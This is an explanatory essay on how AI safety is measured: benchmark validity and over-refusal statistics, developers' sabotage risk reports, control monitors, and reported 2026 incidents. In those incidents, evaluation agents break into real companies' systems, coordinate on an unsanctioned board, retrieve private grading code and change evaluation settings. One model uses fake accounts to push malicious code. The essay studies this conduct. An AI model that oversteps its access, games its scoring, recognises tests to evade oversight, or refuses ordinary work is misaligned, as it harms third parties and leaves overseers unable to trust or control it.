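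In a test of ten leading models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of about 1,500 cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best, lied in 26.6%. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more computing power tended to be better informed but not more honest, a difference that a test should be able to reveal if it measures accuracy and honesty separately.

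The negative correlation probably exaggerates the decline in honesty. An answer counts as a lie only if it clearly contradicts a consistent belief of the model. A weak model that lacks such a belief, or writes something too vague to interpret, therefore counts as not lying. Some of the situations also effectively instruct the model to write something misleading, so a model that follows instructions better may lie more. Lying on instruction is still a fault, but it involves misuse as much as a system deceiving the people in charge of it.

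### Agents that are too weak to do harm

Incompetence can look like safety in tests of agents too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks, 24 of which measured only unsafe behaviour and did not check whether the agent could do useful work. An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on such a test. The paper also cites researchers who attacked web-browsing agents with hidden instructions and described the agents' defence as largely "security by incompetence", because the agents often started to obey the attacker but were not capable enough to finish the task.

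A safety score that counts inaction as safe may fall sharply when the next model is more capable, even if its goals and training are the same. One remedy is to score only the cases where the agent took a relevant action. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) does this for eight models that operate phones. General ability had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but only 0.24 with choosing the safe action when the model did act. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 each completed about 53% of ordinary phone tasks, but when they acted at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%.

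Eight models are too few to estimate the lower correlation precisely, but the large contrast between these two suggests that developers can make agents of similar ability behave very differently.

### An audit of four agent benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model could rely on a single agent-safety score. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents have done and judges whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so most of the findings concern the other three benchmarks.

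R-Judge's main score rewards a model that exercises no judgement at all. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / ( precision + recall )

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, for an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model in the main comparison, but scored only 0.702. A company that chose a monitor for its agents by F1 score could end up with one that flags everything, which people would soon learn to ignore.

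The three main benchmarks also put the models in very different orders, as these four examples show.

| Model | Harmless records correctly cleared (R-Judge) | Hidden instructions resisted (InjecAgent) | Safety on harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 32% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79% | 94% | 42% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 58% | 78% | 24% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at clearing harmless records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good result may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. Wang and colleagues do not take the disagreement between the tests as proof that any of them is bad, since each covers different behaviour. But because the results differ, a company can make its model look safe or unsafe by choosing which one to publish.

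The audit also shows how small samples can mislead. After testing seven models, the researchers saw an apparent trade-off. Models that were better at clearing harmless records did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

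Wang and colleagues then compared capability, measured by scores on MMLU and GPQA, with two kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at simulated customer service and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do better at work that a customer would pay for, but worse at avoiding the kind of act that matters for loss of control.

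That second result became much weaker as the researchers added models. The correlation was +0.07 for 19 further models and −0.16 for all 40. These estimates are uncertain enough that the original relationship may still hold, or may have been partly an accident of which models the researchers chose first. The evidence does not support a general claim that capability makes models behave worse, and it gives even less support to the hope that capability will make them behave well.

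Developers' choices may matter more than either. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety from one company to another. The audit cannot show which part of a company's training caused these differences, but they are a reason to doubt that safety scores measure only capability.

### Tests that share a name

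The 2024 study compared safety tests with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also compared safety tests with one another. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank models in roughly the same order. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks on the same subject usually agreed. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, and some pairs meant to measure the same property, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, had correlations near or below zero.

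BBQ is their clearest example of a mislabeled test. Its accuracy score was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. The finding agrees with the 2024 result for BBQ's settled questions, and it matters commercially because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

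A benchmark's scoring method can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used an AI model to grade free-form answers produced similar rankings, whatever they were meant to measure. The race and gender versions of one bias test also agreed more closely than two different tests of gender bias did.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between bias tests does not necessarily mean the tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several unrelated faults. Even so, a company whose model improves on one test cannot honestly claim that the model has become less biased in general.

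Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the separate qualities that safety tests share. They ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes stronger from weaker test-takers. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation. They found no single quality that could be called safety, and strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

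The contextual-harm factor may partly reflect how its two benchmarks are scored. One covers general harmful requests and the other covers health, and they are the only two of the eight benchmarks that search answers for particular phrases instead of using a trained model to judge them. The result for refusals looks more reliable. Two leading refusal tests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and of between −0.67 and −0.77 with a test of over-refusal, and Desai and colleagues found the same inverse relationship. A developer can therefore raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more of everything, so the score means little unless the developer also reports how the model treats harmless requests.

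All these measurements assume that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect models that behave differently when tested. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, either on every question or only on some. A model that is cautious only on some questions produces odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Looking for these patterns caught at least 80% of such cases, but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. To catch a model that is cautious on every question, the method needs earlier results from the same model. Models told to be cautious are also probably easier to catch than a model that has learned by itself to recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

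### From a score to a level of risk

A test can be independent of capability, agree with similar tests and still reveal little about catastrophic risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly report the share of answers that pass or fail. Engineers assess the risk of an accident by considering how likely it is and how much damage it would do. But only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

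A pass rate does not measure how likely harm is, because it ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Self-harm came up in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations and hate in about 14. The estimated rate of bad answers is therefore about 1 in 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a much larger relative difference than between the failure rates alone.

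Very few users are trying to build a biological weapon, so for weapons this rate would be close to zero for almost any model. A safety measure therefore also has to account for severity. A benchmark that reports one pass rate for requests for insults and pathogens ignores severity because it gives both kinds of refusal the same weight.

Yu and colleagues also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for dangers that researchers had already identified, using prewritten questions. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, only six directly tested for tendencies such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Most published safety scores therefore cover familiar kinds of bad answers, which are also the kinds customers and journalists are most likely to notice.

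## What developers' risk reports credit for low risk

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Because the developer has to explain its reasoning, readers can check how much of the conclusion depends on alignment training. A model might instead pose little risk because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, or because the people and software around it would stop it in time. If a low rating rests mostly on those other reasons, it is weak evidence that alignment training has reduced the risk.

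### How the argument works

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial report on the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, knew of no other leading developer that had published such a document. They called it a risk report, not a safety case, because it described the current level of risk without arguing that this level met a fixed standard.

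The developers were concerned about sabotage by a model that does much of the work inside an AI company or a government. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back effort on safety research or distort its results. It might plant flaws in code to help later models, or poison the data that trains them. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on the company's own. It might also interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

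For each route, the pilot report states how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities, its goals and habits, and the company's chances of catching misbehaviour. To assess ability for its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined whether the model could reason without writing its reasoning down, keep a secret, and act carefully and decisively. Evidence on its goals and habits comes from simulated situations that tempt it to misbehave, experience with earlier models, and checks on the training process. The safeguards include software that searches records of the model's work, reviews of code changes, and isolated computing environments called sandboxes.

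In the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4, the main model they assessed, had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They thought neither point was enough alone. They found this evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would take a long, careful plan, but less so about harm from a single act.

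The August 2026 report makes the structure more formal. It divides misalignment into kinds: faults that Anthropic knows about, unknown faults that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown faults that appear only in particular contexts. For the routes it covers, the risk is

risk = Σ *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* × *uᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that a fault of kind *i* exists, *hᵢ* is the harm to expect if it does, and *uᵢ* is the fraction of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Alignment training should lower *p*, limited ability lowers *h*, and safeguards lower *u*.

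The three factors are connected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of its argument depends on this claim. If models can't hide bad behaviour, finding none in testing is good evidence that they are well behaved, and monitoring is likely to catch them if they are not.

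As an invented example, suppose a hidden fault has a 2% chance of existing, a model with the fault has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and the safeguards fail 20% of the time. The risk is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.02%. If alignment training is less reliable than the company thinks, so that the fault is ten times as likely, and nothing else changes, the risk is 0.2%. But if the model can also hide what it is doing, its clean record is weak evidence that the fault is absent, it can carry out a longer plan, and monitoring misses more. If the three probabilities are then 20%, 50% and 80%, the risk is 8%, or 400 times the first estimate.

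### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating stayed the same through two reports and then rose.

| Report | Main models | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |

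Anthropic said it made the change because its uncertainty had increased. According to thezvi, the report concludes that its separate claims would still make the covered risk very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" out of caution. thezvi agrees with the higher rating and points out that a lower one was hardly possible, because the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

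The report lists four main limitations. Models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Some context-dependent faults might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it grows. Most of these are doubts about whether Anthropic would notice a badly aligned model. The company was therefore less sure of its measurements, but had not concluded that its alignment training had become worse.

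One argument in the report is that Anthropic has deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found their bad behaviour easy to spot, which suggests that an accidental fault of that size would also be easy to spot. But the company said it was less confident in this argument after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. Such experiments can only show that the faults researchers managed to create were easy to spot.

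Anthropic also narrowed what it was assessing. Its February report on Opus 4.6 counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of catastrophe. The August version excludes honest mistakes and careless code, and thezvi objects that it therefore misses harm an agent causes incidentally while pursuing something else. The change makes "misalignment" more precise, but the two ratings do not cover quite the same risk.

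The report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. Most coverage led with the misalignment rating, but The Next Web considered the gap in the biological-weapons filters the most serious disclosure. thezvi lists other lapses from the report, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Grading the reasoning can weaken a monitor that reads it, just as training against a probe can weaken the probe.

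### What METR agreed with

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has reviewed these reports since the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic's internal reviewers did the same. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026 and disagreed mainly about the model's awareness of being tested, which it thought might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment.

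In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

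If METR is right, the same models with somewhat worse alignment training would probably have received the same rating. The training may still have had some effect, and keeping the risk low will depend more on alignment training and safeguards as models become more capable. METR found the evidence about both inadequate.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

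*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and accepts free use of companies' models but not their money. Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of Anthropic's pilot report, used to run a charity that funded the organisation METR grew out of. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. These are good reasons to give less weight to METR's agreement that risk is low, but weaker reasons to dismiss its criticisms, which an overly friendly reviewer would be more likely to leave out.

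### How long limited ability will last

To argue that a model poses low risk because its abilities are limited, a developer needs a test that the model fails. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. Those weaknesses also make a model worse at sabotage, but developers are working hard to fix them because of customer demand.

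METR has been more critical of Anthropic's argument about automated research, where the concern is that AI could speed up AI development beyond what people can manage. In May, METR (2026) said that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR had far more access to private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. So even if the models' limited ability justified a low risk rating in July 2026, it may not do so within a year or two.

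METR has also begun to assess risk directly instead of only reviewing a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of agents used inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Direct assessment makes it harder for a company to choose which dangers and evidence to discuss, although METR still depends on the companies for access.

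### The break-ins of summer 2026

In cybersecurity tests, a model tries to break into a simulated network so that researchers can measure how dangerous the model could be. Evidence emerged during the summer that models from several developers, pursuing these difficult tasks with fewer safeguards, had reached real systems instead.

In the largest incident, in July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also said that five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky,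 So8res and Sabien (2026), who want AI development stopped, date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the company's first public account to the end of July.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but it missed a set containing the fourth, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

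The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

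In all of Anthropic's cases, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models. This is normal in such tests, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. The models still had their alignment training, so the incidents are some evidence of how the trained models behave without those safeguards, but not of how well the safeguards work.

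Anthropic concluded that the behaviour in its four cases was misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cases to a failure of operational security and two alignment faults (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task). It says the company had described both faults in earlier system cards, which means Anthropic had released models with weaknesses it already knew about.

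The company has not always put it this way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic sent Congress a letter saying the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from it. Anthropic's chief executive conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they carried on after seeing signs that the systems were real.

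These events also weaken the argument that Anthropic's safeguards would catch a misbehaving model. thezvi notes that Anthropic noticed its own incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records, and asks how the company can be sure of noticing next time. In the cases it missed, the model was not even trying to hide.

In response to the incidents, OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Guest and colleagues thought the Sydney chatbot might have had a similar effect, but the fault behind the OpenAI incidents did much more harm.

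### Two ways to read the incidents

Defenders of current alignment training can point out that the tests were unusual. The models' task was to break into computers, and Anthropic's models had been given a false account of where they were, so they may have broken into real systems thinking those systems were fake. Ordinary customers rarely ask for anything similar, and the publicly released Claude Fable 5 has filters against hacking. Anthropic's first search of the 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have gone online found only three break-ins.

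Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five of the institute's runs. These results are harder to excuse, because the institute had intended the internet connection and so misconfiguration cannot explain them. The rate is not comparable with Anthropic's three in 141,000, because the institute counted a wider range of actions and many of Anthropic's models may never have tried to go online. But the difference suggests that a low count can partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

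The test conditions partly resembled those of a real product, because members of Project Glasswing already had Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity filters. Models have also misbehaved in tests that did not involve hacking. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, for example, some models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

Commercial incentives could plausibly explain this recklessness. Customers pay for agents that finish difficult tasks rather than give up at the first obstacle. Persistence does no harm in most jobs, so customers have no reason to complain about an agent that would go too far if it had the chance. OpenAI's agents seemed to look for information about how they would be scored, much as one would expect of models that had learned to pursue a reward. But none of the investigations compared the same model with and without a particular kind of training, so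 they cannot establish that training for customers caused the recklessness, and a model with less alignment training might have behaved worse.

The incidents are therefore good evidence that training can produce a model that satisfies millions of customers and still has a dangerous fault, though they are poor evidence of how often deployed products misbehave. The fault matters more because Anthropic, in its own report, expects catastrophic harm to come more from models used inside the company than from those its customers use. An agent working for days on a developer's own computers, with broad access and a difficult goal, resembles the agents in these tests more than it resembles a chatbot answering questions.

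Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that later models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Improved training would mean that alignment work reduced the kind of behaviour that matters for loss of control. But if the newer models behaved better because they recognised the tests, they may be just as reckless when they think a task is real. Researchers could find out by repeating the tests while suppressing the models' suspicion that they are being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

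## Which safety research companies would do anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to fix the faults behind the 2026 incidents, whatever they believed about catastrophes, because a model that breaks into strangers' computers is bad for business. If a company would pay for a technique anyway in order to sell its product, a grant or career devoted to that technique changes little, even where the technique reduces risk.

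The chance that a company would do the work anyway can reverse a funder's choice between projects. In an invented example, one project would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, but there is a 90% chance that a company would do it anyway. Another would lower it by only 0.1 points, but the chance that a company would do it is 10%. Funding the first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 points on average and funding the second lowers it by 0.09, so the second is the better choice even though its technique is weaker.

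Without outside funding, a company might do the research later or less well, so funding it can get the work done sooner or better. Funding can also do harm, because a company that receives a grant for research it had already planned can spend the savings on making its models more capable.

Nobody can observe what companies would have done without outside safety research, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from what companies publish, what they have reasons to work on and how they use their computing power.

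### Eighty papers from three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. They sorted the papers into 11 areas and considered how work in each might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

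| Research area | Papers | Likely effect on the product's usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, by making models easier to improve |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Sometimes reveals ways to make models more capable |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | May make agents less valuable |
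| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable and could open new markets |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | None, except by allowing wider deployment |
| Model organisms (models given dangerous faults for study) | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Helps agents work together |
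| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | None, except by allowing wider deployment |

The four largest areas account for 86% of the papers, and three of them have a fairly clear link to products or regulation. The link is weaker for the fourth, interpretability, since customers rarely notice it and its economic benefits are uncertain. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than commercial incentives do.

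By contrast, the three companies published only three papers on honesty, although customers badly want reliable answers. They may have kept other work private because a rival could use it to improve a competing product. Paper counts therefore tend to understate the research that companies have most reason to do, since they often have little reason to publish it. Companies may also withhold work on robustness to avoid teaching attackers how to defeat their safeguards.

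The categories are broad, too. "Better human feedback" covers both RLHF, which improves today's products, and debate between AI systems, which is still too speculative to help companies sell anything. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour research that benefits them sooner. Funding research on debate could still make a difference, even though companies publish more in this category than in any other.

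Companies will also pay for safety evaluations, because regulators increasingly require them and a good result helps a company's reputation. But companies have a reason to design tests that their models will pass. An outside firm that depends on their business may have the same reason, much as an accountant may be lenient with a client. Independent funding can therefore improve work that companies would do anyway.

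### Predictions from 2024

Delaney and colleagues named three areas with few papers in which they did not expect companies' incentives to improve much. A company that builds model organisms risks alarming the public, encouraging regulation and creating evidence that it knew how its products could be unsafe, which might count against it in a negligence case. When AI systems from several developers interact badly, it can be hard to tell whom to blame, so no developer has a strong reason to prevent such accidents. Research on fundamentally different ways to build AI takes too long for most business plans.

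Anthropic has since built many model organisms, including the model with a hidden motive, which it used to test its interpretability tools. Delaney and colleagues had noted that the company's researchers pioneered the method and might keep using it even if that seemed to go against the company's interests.

Control has changed more. It had no papers in the 2024 count, but Anthropic now runs a system that checks its agents' actions and blocks dangerous ones. In August 2026 the system blocked about one action in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. A company whose agents work on its own computers has an obvious interest in stopping them from doing damage. That interest was much weaker when most models only answered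 questions.

The range of safety research that companies would do anyway therefore grows as their products change. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising. Outside money is useful for funding that work, although the timing alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic took up control research because of the outsiders' work or because of the new agents.

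### Harms after release

Commercial incentives can also discourage research on a product's faults. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They used an OpenAI model to help select the papers and sort them into eight categories.

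The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and left research on bias to academics. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems of deployed systems, such as medical and financial use, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down the harm their products do.

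Their comparison with universities supports this only weakly. Academics have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same problems. They may have published little on them because companies hold the records of how people use deployed systems, as Strauss and colleagues also point out. The searches covered only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed papers that discuss these problems only in the main text.

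Few of the neglected harms could amount to a catastrophe, but companies' choices of what to study influence other researchers. After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for shared authorship, the companies' papers on generative AI averaged about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for the universities' papers.

### Computing power as a measure of effort

Computing power is a better measure of what a company is willing to give up for safety research than a count of papers, which gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand for it has historically exceeded supply, so the company could usually have sold the computing time it spent on safety.

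In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company included the allocation figures partly because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development. These figures compare the computing power used for AI development and for safety research over a single week, 13–20 July, so one large training run could make them unrepresentative.

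Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share does not measure its overall effort on safety. A small team designing a good test, for example, may use very little. This caveat should matter less as AI systems do more of the research, because computing power then supplies labour as well as running experiments. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models did the rating, so the figure is partly a self-assessment.

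Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish such figures regularly and have an independent auditor check them. In their example disclosure, capability research gets 64% of computing power, customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4%, and other research, including safety, 4%, which is about 6% of all research computing.

Even a small share of a company's computing budget can be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Four per cent of that would be about $400 million, nearly as much as the company spent on all its computing in 2023.

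As a company grows, a fixed pledge to safety research can also become a small share of its computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If computing power grew as fast, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the amount three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team behind this work in 2024.

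Even audited figures depend on what is counted as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, assume that companies will relabel their work if a rule gives them a reason to. They would rather count some harmless research as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. Anthropic had less reason to relabel its work in its September figures because they were not tied to any limit, but a legal minimum for safety research would immediately give companies a reason to do so.

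The effect of extra safety research also depends on what the company gives up for it. If the company diverts computing power from serving customers, more capable models still arrive on schedule. If it diverts the computing power from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better products. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates which option leaves customers better off for the same reduction in risk. At least 73% of one leading developer's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. At that share, the paper's model implies that customers would be better off if the extra computing power came from capability research.

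A company's current allocation also depends partly on its rivals. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. Under such an agreement, all companies might therefore do some safety research that none would do alone.

### Removing obstacles to sales

Some people think it is mostly futile to look for safety research without commercial value, because nearly all practical safety work removes some obstacle to selling AI. Robustness lets customers use AI in surgery or driverless cars, where a mistake can kill. Honesty makes a system's answers worth paying for, and interpretability could help a company comply with laws that require it to explain automated decisions.

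The publication data fit this view at first sight. Of the 80 papers in the 2024 review, 72 were about human feedback, interpretability, robustness, evaluations or honesty, all of which could improve products at least indirectly. Even work on unlearning and control can fit the view, since companies can sell a less dangerous system to more people.

But that makes the claim too easy to satisfy, because almost anything that makes a system safer will remove an obstacle for some customer. Companies still have to decide which obstacles are worth paying to remove. Unlearning, control and safe interaction between AI systems all had potential commercial value in 2024, yet the three companies published a total of two papers on these topics. Commercial value is therefore a poor guide to what research companies will do unless it is large, comes soon and is hard for rivals to copy.

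Customers also stop paying for more reliability once a product is good enough for their purposes, which may be long before it can withstand attacks by a determined expert. Companies would probably do the research needed to satisfy customers anyway, but they may neglect the research needed to resist such attacks, even though papers on both fall into the same category.

### The clean-energy argument

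Supporters of a negative alignment tax draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same commercial incentives. They think companies will adopt safety measures that pay for themselves, and they compare these measures to clean energy. Solar power cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. In 2015 Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, decided to switch to renewable electricity because it was cheaper and its price more stable, not out of concern for the environment. The supporters' main example from AI is RLHF, which developers who care little about catastrophe use to stay competitive.

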